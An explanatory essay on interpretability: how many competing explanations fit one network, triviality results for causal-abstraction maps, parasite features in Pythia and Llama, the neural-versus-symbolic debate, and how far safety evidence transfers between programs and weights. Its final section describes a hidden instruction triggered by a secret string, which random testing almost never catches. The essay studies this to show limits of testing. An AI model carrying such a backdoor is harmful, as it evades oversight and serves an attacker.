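They found 85 circuits that computed "exclusive or" perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations, and found 536 on average. A single unit can have more than one reading. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both its inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It computes "or" if outputs of 1 and 2 both count as "on", but "and" if only 2 does.

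They also worked in the other direction, starting with two programs for "exclusive or" and searching the network for their variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each program. With the 45,543 readings of circuits, that makes 45,702 explanations of one network.

When the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates brought no clear further drop. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

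These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. A circuit also only has to work in isolation, so a network with redundant components will contain many circuits that qualify. The 159 mappings are more troubling, because interchange interventions are supposed to distinguish between programs with the same outputs, and here two different programs passed perfectly.

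Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from tiny networks, but think anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale needs to show that it does. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

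### When the mapping does the work

If any alignment map is allowed, the test becomes almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any program for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
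- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the program's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because a layer's state identifies the input, so the map can recover the input and calculate the program's variable itself. When a researcher swaps that variable, the map converts the result into a state that leads to the output the program would give. In the addition example, such a map could do the addition itself. For the input 1, 2, 4, it could give s = 3 even if the network never added 1 and 2. It could then turn the swapped value, 8, into a state that makes the network output 12.

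Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, using small reversible neural networks as maps. In each sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. If the sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the answer is Juana. The program checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named and outputs the other person's name.

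The swaps matched this program perfectly in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map matched it to the program almost perfectly at every stage. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network performs the task. Linear maps were far more informative because they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

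The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be found. On the task with two pairs of objects, one candidate program stored the first object and did all the comparing at the end. Even complex maps matched this program only about half the time. A map fitted to 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million was right on 99 per cent of those examples, presumably because it had memorised them.

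### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers had met this problem before. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock's physical state is always changing slightly, so its states at four successive moments, p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, are all different. If "A" means "p₁ or p₃" and "B" means "p₂ or p₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. Putnam used this argument against the view that to have a mind is to run the right program, since a rock would then have a mind. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

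Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. To run a program, a system must also satisfy conditionals such as "if it were in state A, it would go to state B", even if it never enters state A. Chalmers also objected to artificial states like "p₁ or p₃". On his account, a program's state has several components. Each component needs its own part of the physical system, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

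In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered with the weaker claim that, over a limited period, any open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. This may be enough for a debate about minds, but it doesn't help someone who extracts a program from a network, because they want to know what the network would do with untried inputs.

Much of Chalmers's reply also applies to networks, and it is easier to apply there because interchange interventions directly test what would have happened if an internal value had been different, and researchers can run as many as they like. But the reply doesn't defeat Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Their maps give the right answer for every swap of values from real runs, and after the conversion each variable has its own place. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality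 argument than Putnam's.

The complaint about artificial states still applies, because an unrestricted map can group a network's states as arbitrarily as "p₁ or p₃". The theorem is less troubling than Putnam's case, though, because the networks it covers, unlike a rock, already perform the task and keep all the information in their inputs.

Geiger and colleagues respond by treating "implement" as a weaker claim. They accept that a network implements every program for which a suitable map exists, since each map would let someone control the network predictably. But few of these programs explain much. A good explanation also has to predict what the network will do with new inputs and after further training.

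### Restricting the map

The most common fix is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. These maps can combine and rescale a network's values, but they can't recover the input and run the program by themselves, so the theorem about unrestricted maps no longer applies.

Allowing only linear maps may exclude correct explanations, though. Researchers have found recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear way, and language models that seem to arrange numbers along a helix. This is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title: researchers can miss what a network does if they allow only linear maps, but they can find almost anything if they allow any map, and there is no principled way to choose a point in between.

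Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. Imagine a network that adds all three numbers at once and stores the total in unit a, which it outputs. A spare unit, b, holds x + y, but nothing reads it. A researcher could define s as b and z as a − b, which is a linear map:

| | a | b | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run on 1, 2, 4** | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Run on 5, 3, 1** | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
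| **First run with s swapped** | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The output is 12, as the program predicts, and the prediction also holds for any other pair of inputs. Yet setting b to zero would never change an ordinary answer. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit of this kind. They accept that it implements the step-by-step program in their minimal sense, though they grant that many people would say it doesn't.

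Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) take the stricter view in *Parasite Features*. They call a map a *parasite feature* if it joins a direction that distinguishes two groups of inputs to an unrelated direction that changes outputs. They proved that a linear map can always join the two directions if the groups are separated clearly enough, and that even a rotation can under stricter conditions.

They then found such features in real language models. One was for a made-up rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. There is no reason to expect Pythia-1B to follow this rule, but swapping the "gender" value between sentences changed whether a singular or a plural verb was more likely.

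Their other main example was more plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it might do so by the method taught in school, using a variable to track whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map worked well, including on sums the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

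The variable was probably not a real carry. The direction that distinguished the two kinds of sum was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The corresponding directions for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, were not at right angles. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten. When they removed both carry directions from the model's internal state, its accuracy barely fell, from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This test is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

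Restricting the map therefore keeps the map from doing all the computation. Showing that the network uses the variable in ordinary runs takes further evidence, such as whether the network still works when the variable is removed.

### Shorter programs and new inputs

Preferring short programs makes explanations easier to read, but it doesn't reliably identify the program a network runs. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The parity networks that Shaw and colleagues trained even behaved like the longer of two programs.

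Geiger and colleagues offer a better argument for simplicity. Both people and neural networks seem to learn by compressing what they have seen, so a short program is more likely to predict how they will handle something new. But the length of the map between the program and the network counts too, so a one-line program is no simpler than a long one if the map does all the computation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

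New inputs can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but only if they differ from those examples in whatever the map memorised. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused the same names. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer match the program to the model with random weights. In the trained model, complex maps still matched perfectly and linear maps did fairly well. This is good evidence that the trained model contains something like the program's variable and the random one doesn't.

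Researchers can use an extracted program to choose new inputs to try. Geiger and colleagues point out that a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the step-by-step method should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They also cite research in which variables found inside language models helped predict whether the models would handle variations on a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

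Even so, swaps cannot show that the adding network ignores its spare unit, because they give the right result for every pair of inputs. Showing this would take a different kind of test, such as removing the unit.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a method for a narrower question, whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The method, Congruity, has three steps:

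1. Alter parts of the first network that don't affect the task. This gives a variant that should still run the same program.
2. Check whether the first network's internal states are more similar to those of its variant or to those of the second network. Two networks count as similar if a linear function can convert each one's states into the other's.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat the comparison with many variants.

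If the networks work differently, each will nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they work in the same way, the variant should be closer only about half the time. With f as the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is

1 − |2f − 1|

so f = 0.5 gives a score of 1, and f = 0.95 gives 0.1.

The researchers tested the method on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. The researchers built a transformer for each program and made 100 variants of it. Networks with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore also seems to reflect partial resemblance.

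They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the recipient. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and it is unclear why. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

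Congruity still requires some circuit analysis, because someone has to know which parts of a network can change without affecting the task. The researchers proved upper and lower limits on how different two explanations can be, given how similar the networks' states are. But these limits are useful only if the explanations are fairly specific, because a description as loose as "it gives the right answers" fits so many different networks that the similarity of two of them means little.

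A high score also doesn't show that an account of either network is correct. In principle, a researcher could test an extracted program by compiling it and comparing the result with the original network. But a low score would be hard to interpret, because the two networks might store the same variable in different forms. For example, a linear function can turn the one-hot target positions in Tracr's sorter into the single numbers that its compressed version seems to use, but no linear function can do the reverse. This mismatch would lower the score even if both networks sort by the same steps.

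## Whether neural and symbolic are two kinds or the ends of a scale

Compilers and decompilers connect programs and networks in both directions, so it is tempting to think that "symbolic" and "neural" describe the two ends of a scale. As an argument, this has four premises:

1. Compilers can turn programs into the weights of a transformer.
2. Decompilers can turn the weights of some trained transformers into short programs.
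3. Some networks lie in between, because people wrote part of them and training determined the rest.
4. If a series of small steps connects two things, no sharp line separates them.

The conclusion is that neural and symbolic systems differ only in degree, along one scale.

The claim about compilers is well supported because, although Tracr handles only small programs, a looped transformer that runs SUBLEQ can execute any program that fits in its memory. The claim about decompilers is true but limited in scope. Huang and colleagues' method worked on only some small networks, and nobody has decompiled a whole language model.

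Networks between the neural and symbolic ends exist. Cajal produces some, and Transformer Programs move gradually from blends to discrete choices during training. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) gives a simpler example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a unit's input x into an output between 0 and 1. Inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 give outputs of 0.62 and 0.38. Making the unit's incoming weights 20 times as large changes the inputs to 10 and −10 and the outputs to 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the unit works like a switch. Factors between 1 and 20 give intermediate behavior.

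The four premises support only the claim that no sharp line separates neural from symbolic, so the step to a single scale is the argument's weak point. Day and night have no sharp line between them either, but noon and midnight are still very different. Things can also vary gradually in more than one respect. Colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation, so they can't all be arranged on a single scale.

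### If any computer can imitate any other

A more basic objection is that nobody ever doubted that programs and networks could be translated into each other. In 1988, Smolensky considered whether distinguishing symbolic from subsymbolic computation was futile, since digital computers simulate networks and networks can simulate digital computers. The same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionists accepted that a network can implement a symbolic machine. On this view, Tracr only demonstrates what both sides already believed.

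Decompiling looks even easier. The language model Qwen3.5-0.8B already runs as a program made up of some code for multiplying matrices and a file of 0.8 billion weights. If any translation into a program counts, every network is symbolic, and the word no longer distinguishes one network from another.

Smolensky distinguished a program that simulates a network from a traditional symbolic model by what their symbols stand for. The simulator's symbols stand for the activity of units and the strengths of connections, while the symbols in a traditional model of language stand for things like words and verbs. So the simulator is a program, but it doesn't describe the task in terms of the concepts people use to think about it.

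Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for something else, a mapping that preserves structure. It isn't enough to have a physical code for each symbol, because the way symbols combine must also correspond to something physical. They describe a mapping F from expressions to physical states with a rule like this:

F[P & Q] = B(F[P], F[Q])

B is a fixed physical relation, which could be as simple as one state being next to another. In (P & Q) & R, the rule applies twice, so B joins P to Q and also joins P & Q to R. They also require that this physical structure cause the system's behavior.

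These answers suggest a better version of the scale argument. A translation is informative if it is short and its parts correspond to parts of the network that do the same work. Both conditions come in degrees. The simulator of Qwen is far too long, because it includes every weight. The 16-million-line translation of one of Huang and colleagues' networks preserves the network's structure but is also far too long. The three-line program that remained after pruning meets both conditions. The unrestricted maps in the triviality argument don't meet the second condition, because the map can do all the computation that is credited to the program.

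This reply seems right, and it offers something measurable, namely how well a short program describes a network. But that is only part of what people have meant by "symbolic".

### Measuring a network in bits

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, worked on a way to measure the complexity of a transformer. Imagine that two people have the same list of questions, but only one of them has the answers. The sender could transmit a network and then whatever information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. If the network gives the right answer a probability of p, the correction costs −log₂ p bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of one quarter and nothing for a probability of 1. The total is

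bits for the network + bits for the corrections

A network that memorises everything needs no corrections but takes many bits to describe. The best network under this measure captures only the regularities in the answers.

The difficult part is deciding how many bits a set of weights should cost. Shaw and colleagues used a measure that makes weights cheap if they cluster around a few values, as compiled weights do. A weight also costs little if its exact value doesn't matter. They then trained transformers on parity and compared them with one whose starting weights came from the compiler ALTA:

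| Starting weights | What training rewarded | Bits for the weights | Correct on training inputs (%) | Correct on longer inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | Right answers | – | 100 | 56.4 |
| **Random** | Right answers and a short description | 2,800,000 | 100 | 60.4 |
| **Compiled** | Right answers and a short description | 870 | 100 | 100 |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the networks that started from random weights had learned little that applied to longer inputs. The compiled solution scores much better on the measure, but gradient descent didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure in a simpler network to the clusters. The hand-set weights formed several narrow clusters, which training merged into one broad cluster.

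Both networks in the table are perfect on the training inputs, but one's description is about 3,200 times as long as the other's. Lengths in between are also possible. The figure of 2.8 million bits is only an upper limit, because a better code might describe the same weights more briefly. The two networks also compute different functions, since their answers differ on longer inputs.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. For the shortest possible programs, switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, it hardly matters for a billion-bit program, but it is more than ten times as long as the description of the compiled parity network. Comparisons between very short programs, including most of those extracted from transformers, therefore depend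 heavily on the choice of language.

Shaw and colleagues also proved that some measures of this kind are as good as any other in the long run, apart from such a constant. Their proof uses a transformer as an interpreter, with the program stored in extra tokens in front of the input. The remaining weights are the same for every program, so the description is only a constant amount longer than the program. They also describe a way to store the program in the MLP weights, but the number of weights then grows with the square of the program's length. Moving a program from the input into the weights can therefore change how complex a network looks, even if its behavior stays the same.

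### Short programs and small weights

Developers often use *weight decay*, which pushes a network's weights towards zero during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that keeping weights small is closely related to keeping programs short.

The theorem is about looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of a fixed small step. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for some function, which is the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Let W be the smallest total size of the weights in any such transformer that computes the function. If every non-zero weight is one step above or below zero, W is simply the number of non-zero weights. For complicated functions,

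W ≈ K / log₂ K

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

The proof shows how to translate between weights and programs in both directions. To turn weights into a program, you list the non-zero weights and their locations. If there are N non-zero weights, each location takes about log₂ N bits, and a short fixed program then simulates the network from the list. To turn a program into weights, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zeros. If a matrix has a million cells and two of them hold non-zero weights, there are about 500 billion ways to choose those two cells, so the choice stores about 39 bits, or more than 19 per weight. The rest of the transformer reads the pattern, recovers the program and runs it.

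This proof is the best support for a scale of length, because it covers every function, however messy, that a program can compute for all inputs. But its transformer would be very hard to read. The program is encoded across the whole pattern, so no single weight needs to correspond to an instruction. A network can therefore have a short description without having parts that match those of a readable program.

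Musat's theorem also applies only to the best possible weights, and training may not find them. The parity experiment shows how far short training can fall. Musat also found that very wide networks with randomly drawn weights either have large weights in total or almost never produce any output, so small random weights cannot replace searching for short programs.

### Implementation or approximation

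Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that the mind is a symbolic machine and that networks might explain how the brain implements it. They illustrate the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the network, activity in a unit labelled "A and B" excites a unit labelled "A". The labels are only for human readers and don't affect how the network works. The symbolic machine writes down A whenever it encounters the expression "A and B". Because it responds to the expression's form, it can also infer "C or D" from "(C or D) and E".

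They believed human thought needs this kind of structure because people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can understand that the rug is under the chair, for example, can also understand that the chair is under the rug. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. Networks that only associate unstructured representations can't explain much of cognition, but networks with structured representations merely implement a symbolic theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that structure could not be the main disagreement, since many connectionists had tried to build structured representations into networks.

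Tracr's sorter fails Fodor and Pylyshyn's test, even though it is compiled from a program. Each of its variables has a separate place in the residual stream, but its values have no parts. The dimension for "target position 2" does not contain a smaller symbol in the way that "A and B" contains A. The sorter therefore has symbols but no complex expressions. The test does not separate programs from networks, because simple programs can fail it and suitably built networks can pass it.

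In 1988 Smolensky rejected the idea that neural networks merely implement symbolic programs. He expected any description of intuitive thinking in terms of ordinary concepts to be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and thought an exact account was possible only at the level of units and connections. He considered it "a genuine defeat" for his approach if successful networks always turned out to implement exact symbolic programs.

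Decompiled transformers offer some evidence for both sides. The program for finding the most frequent letter matched one network on every test input, so its description in terms of letters and frequencies is practically exact. Other programs match their networks only about 90 per cent of the time, and Smolensky expected this kind of imprecision. The circuits in weight-sparse transformers are also incomplete, because each covers only a few tasks. However, Smolensky's claim was about human intuition, so evidence from small transformers cannot settle it.

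A later article by Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, in *Neurocompositional computing* (2022), makes a single scale less plausible. They separate two principles:

- *Continuity* means that information takes the form of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. What a network learns about "lock" then carries over to "fasten", because the two words have similar vectors.
- *Compositionality* means that complex representations consist of simpler ones. "Unlockable" can mean "not able to be locked" or "able to be unlocked", depending on which parts combine first.

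Traditional symbolic AI had compositionality but not continuity, while most early neural networks had only continuity. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues argue that human thinking has both, and that recent networks succeed partly because they combine the two to a limited degree. They doubt that separate neural and symbolic modules will be enough, since many individual representations need both properties at once. If they are right, the two properties are not opposite ends of one scale, because a system can gain one without losing the other.

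### A production system in a transformer

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a symbolic program in their own language, PSL, and compiled it into a transformer that processes structured expressions. A PSL program is a *production system*, a set of rules that each have a condition and an action. A condition can only check whether variables have certain values, and an action can only set variables.

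In their main task, the input contains one example of a rearrangement and a new string to rearrange in the same way. Suppose the example turns B C V D E into D E V B C, and the new string is F G V J K L. The answer is J K L V F G, because the example swaps what comes before V with what comes after it.

The program first works out the structure of the input. Since V appears in both the example and the new string, the program treats it as a fixed separator. B C and F G then fill the "first part", and D E and J K L fill the "second part". The program stores this information in variables at each token, then writes the answer one token at a time:

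| Written so far | What the program does | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | Starts the second part, as the example's answer does | J |
| J | Continues the second part | K |
| J K | Continues the second part | L |
| J K L | Finds that V follows the second part in the example's answer | V |
| J K L V | Finds that the first part follows V | F |
| J K L V F | Continues the first part | G |

Continuing a part takes only an induction head. Starting a new one is more abstract, because the program has to find the next part in the example and that part's contents in the new string.

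The compiler first translates the rules into a lower-level language based on queries, keys and values, and then into weights. In the transformer, matching a query with a key checks a rule's condition, and the head carries out the action by copying the value. The network uses hard attention and has no MLP layers, since the program only has to copy symbols. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that PSL can express any computation.

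They list 13 properties of symbolic computation, such as having parts that a process can move as wholes, and find 11 of them in this task. Recursion, in which a part contains another part of the same type, is one of those missing. So a system can also be more or less symbolic in their sense, but counting properties is different from measuring the length of a program.

By Smolensky's 1988 standard, this transformer is a mere implementation of the symbolic program, because the program describes it exactly. Smolensky and colleagues say their work shows what transformers can compute, not what they learn. The researchers would regard it as a vindication of symbolic theory if trained language models turned out to use similar mechanisms. GPT-4 could do some tasks of this kind, but its answers alone don't show whether it used anything like the PSL program.

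### Learned symbols

Boleda is more optimistic about what language models have already learned, and thinks that language needs both kinds of processing and that models trained on it develop both. English grammar has fairly strict rules, so "a student are crossing" is wrong. But "a group of students" can take either "is" or "are", because the meaning of "group" interferes with the rule. Word meanings are vaguer still, and no clear rule determines when to use "fast" or "swift". But some distinctions in meaning are sharp, such as the one between the animal and computer senses of "mouse".

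Boleda calls a model's processing *near-symbolic* if a small part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, helps cause the model's handling of a single linguistic construct. Induction heads and heads that track grammatical agreement fit this definition. But the definition concerns whether a function has a specific location in the network, and a small part could still work with continuous values. Evidence of near-symbolic parts therefore doesn't show that a model follows exact rules.

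Browning and LeCun focus on where symbol use comes from. They suggest that if it comes in degrees, the partial successes of language models are a sign of progress, and training may be able to supply the rest. They say the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead treats symbolic reasoning as all or nothing and thinks a system must have it from the start.

In a reply in Noema, Marcus denied holding either view. He accepts that a system might learn to manipulate symbols, and he mentions MYCIN, a symbolic medical program from the 1970s that reasoned with quantities. He mainly objects that Browning and LeCun confuse how a system develops with how it works afterwards. He argues that a network that learns to use symbols would still be a hybrid of the two approaches.

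Marcus is right to separate these questions, and transformers now provide examples of every combination. Tracr's sorter has a written procedure, and the most-frequent-letter network learned one that is just as short. His assessment of deep learning is less accurate today. He thought the systems of the time neither started with nor acquired reliable machinery for manipulating symbols, citing a model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. GPT-6 Astra has since written working network weights in a single reply without running any code, which would be hard to do without tracking thousands of exact values.

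### Six properties, not one

Much of this disagreement comes from using two words for at least six properties:

- **Format:** whether the system's internal values are discrete and separate or continuous and overlapping.
- **Origin:** whether a person wrote the procedure or training found it.
- **Location:** whether the procedure is in the weights or in the input.
- **Exactness:** whether the system always follows its procedure or only usually does.
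- **Length:** how long the shortest known program is that describes the system faithfully.
- **Editing:** how easily a person can make a specific change to what it does.

Here is how seven systems compare:

| | Format | Origin | Location | Exactness | Shortest known program | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracr's sorter** | Discrete | Written | Weights | Exact up to its maximum length | 4 lines | Change a line and recompile |
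| **Loom playing Snake** | Discrete | Written | Input | Exact | 210 instructions, plus the interpreter | Change an instruction |
| **Papailiopoulos's trained computer** | Learned vectors inside, whole numbers outside | Interpreter learned, programs written | Input | Over 99.5% of test runs correct | SUBLEQ's rule nearly matches its behavior | Change an instruction |
| **Most-frequent-letter network** | Continuous averages | Learned | Weights | Its program matches 99 to 100% of outputs | 3 lines | Easy in the program, harder in the network |
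| **LM2's story model** | Discrete | Learned, then compiled | Weights | Exact copy of its source | None much shorter than its 5.7 million non-zero weights | Retrain and recompile |
| **Program-as-Weights email filter** | Continuous | Learned parts, combined to fit a description | Weights and input | Often wrong | None | Rewrite the description |
| **Ordinary language model** | Mostly continuous, with some near-symbolic parts | Learned | Weights and input | Varies by task | None for the whole model | Easy in the prompt, hard in the weights |

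The columns don't put these systems in roughly the same order, as they would if the systems belonged on one scale. LM2's story model is much more symbolic than the most-frequent-letter network by format and exactness, since it uses whole numbers and copies its source perfectly. But the letter network is more symbolic by program length, because three lines describe it and nobody has a short program for the story model.

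The other properties don't predict how easy a system is to edit, either. A user can change the email filter in seconds by rewriting a sentence, although its mechanism is among the hardest in the table to understand. LM2's story model is exact, but someone who wanted it to stop writing about dragons would have no obvious line to change. Where the instructions are located also matters. Loom and the trained computer are equally easy to reprogram because both read their instructions from the input, even though a person designed one interpreter and gradient descent found the other.

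Some of the properties do tend to occur together. People usually write procedures that are short, discrete and exact, because those are the easiest to write and check. Training favours continuous values, because gradient descent needs them. This is why two labels worked well for decades, when nearly every AI system was either a hand-written program or a network trained on examples. Compilers and decompilers make unusual combinations possible, and the labels are no longer much use for predicting the properties of those systems.

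The scale argument is partly right. No sharp line separates neural from symbolic systems, and several of the differences between them are matters of degree. But each of these differences has its own scale, and a system can move towards the symbolic end of one while staying at the neural end of another.

### What is left of the divide

Tasks still differ in whether people know a short program for them. They know one for sorting, copying and playing a miniature version of Breakout, but not for recognising handwritten digits, where Astra's written networks did far worse than trained ones. Browning and LeCun give the example of chairs. Researchers in symbolic AI spent years trying to write rules for such vague categories, and found the work slow, expensive and never finished. A network can learn to recognise chairs from pictures without anyone defining what a chair is.

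Not every function can have a short program, because there are far more functions than short programs. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that answer yes or no to each. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of at most 100 bits, so almost none of these functions has a program that short. Most of the functions are random tables that nobody would want to compute. Recognising digits is far more regular, since a small network can learn it from examples, but its shortest good program may still be much longer than anything a person could write or follow.

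Nobody can be sure that a particular task has no short program, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every function. A failure to find a short program for recognising chairs could mean that none exists or that the people looking missed it. The divide would also move if someone found a readable page of code that recognised digits as well as a trained network does, because digit recognition would then join sorting among the tasks with short known programs.

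Writing weights also remains different from learning them, even when a short program exists for the task. A compiler can produce weights for parity that training failed to find. Training easily finds good weights for recognizing digits, but nobody knows how to write them.

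## Which safety evidence carries over from one design to another

If a company tests a network thoroughly and then replaces it with a program extracted from it, some of the test evidence may still apply, depending on which features of the network that evidence relied on. The same applies when someone compiles a program into weights or trains a new network to do an old one's job.

| Evidence | Example | What it depends on |
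|---|---|---|
| **Proof about code** | The four-line program sorts every list of different numbers | The exact rules by which the code runs |
| **Finding about a mechanism** | An attention head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | The internal steps of one network, on the kinds of input that researchers examined |
| **Behavioural test** | A network and a program choose the same move in thousands of game states | The choice of test inputs |
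| **Knowledge of training** | Transformers that learn parity from final answers tend to count the 1s | The training method, the data and the network's design |

Behavioural tests are the easiest to repeat on a new system because they need only inputs and outputs, but results from one system don't automatically apply to another. Papailiopoulos's hand-built and trained SUBLEQ machines passed similar tests, yet the trained one still occasionally corrupted a memory cell.

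Of these kinds of evidence, knowledge of training depends most on a system's history. When Goworek and colleagues had Astra identify altered language models, its best results relied on traces that training had left in the weights. Making the same alteration by hand might leave no such traces.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* compares two idealised ways to choose a network that fits the training data. One accepts any network that fits. The other draws weights at random until a set fits, which favours functions that many sets of weights produce. When a wide network learns a task that a narrow one could do, the number of examples that is enough to guarantee success grows in proportion to the wide network's width with random drawing, and to the square of that width if any fitting network is accepted. The design, data and training score can be identical in the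 two cases, so an auditor who knew only those would not know which guarantee applied.

### From a program to its weights

A proof about a program also covers the compiled transformer if the compiler is correct, the arithmetic is exact and nothing else in the network interferes.

CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code, is the standard example of a correct compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. A computer has checked the proof that CompCert preserves a program's behavior, so anything proved about the C program also holds for the machine code. The proofs took a lot of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post about a programming language for verified software, reports that they have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

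Cajal has a correctness proof too, for a much smaller language. Tracr's users have relied on checks instead. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) compiled 121 programs and ran each one through Tracr's built-in validator, which rejects some programs that Tracr would translate incorrectly. It then compared each transformer with its program on 1,000 inputs. A proof about one of these programs applies to its transformer only if the two behave the same way, and the evidence that they do is this behavioural test.

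Exact arithmetic matters because a proof about whole numbers assumes that 257 stays 257, but Qwen's number format rounds it to 256. Interference becomes a problem when the compiled part sits inside a larger trained network. A proof that a compiled calculator adds correctly doesn't show that the surrounding language model will give it the right numbers or use its answer.

### From weights to a program

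A finding about a program extracted from a network holds for the network only where the two agree. The best published match is probably for Astra's Breakout network, where two extracted programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

Suppose a program and the network disagree on a share p of all states. The chance of seeing no mismatch in n independent samples is

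(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 49,189, this falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/49,189, so with 95 per cent confidence, the two disagree on at most about 0.006 per cent of states.

This limit assumes that the samples are independent, but successive states in a game are very similar. If the effective number of independent samples were a tenth of the number tested, the limit would be 0.06 per cent. Even at a rate of 0.006 per cent per move, the chance of at least one mismatch in 10,000 moves is about 46 per cent.

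The limit also applies only to states that come up as often in use as they did in the test. Suppose a language model contains a hidden instruction that becomes active when the model reads one particular string of ten letters. There are about 140 trillion such strings, so a test of 49,189 random ones has about a one in three billion chance of including the right one, but an attacker who knows the string can activate the instruction on the first attempt. Passing a random test is therefore reasonable evidence about ordinary use, but almost no evidence about inputs that someone has chosen.

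For the Breakout network, there is better evidence than sampling, because the agents derived their programs from the weights.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* considers idealised transformers that round every number to a fixed precision and have no position encodings. If two of them give the same outputs on every input up to a certain length, they give the same outputs on all inputs, and one can calculate a sufficient length from their sizes. The proof combines the two transformers into a simple machine that reads an input and tracks whether they have disagreed yet. This machine can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. If the two transformers can disagree, they therefore disagree on some input no longer than the longest path through the machine's states.

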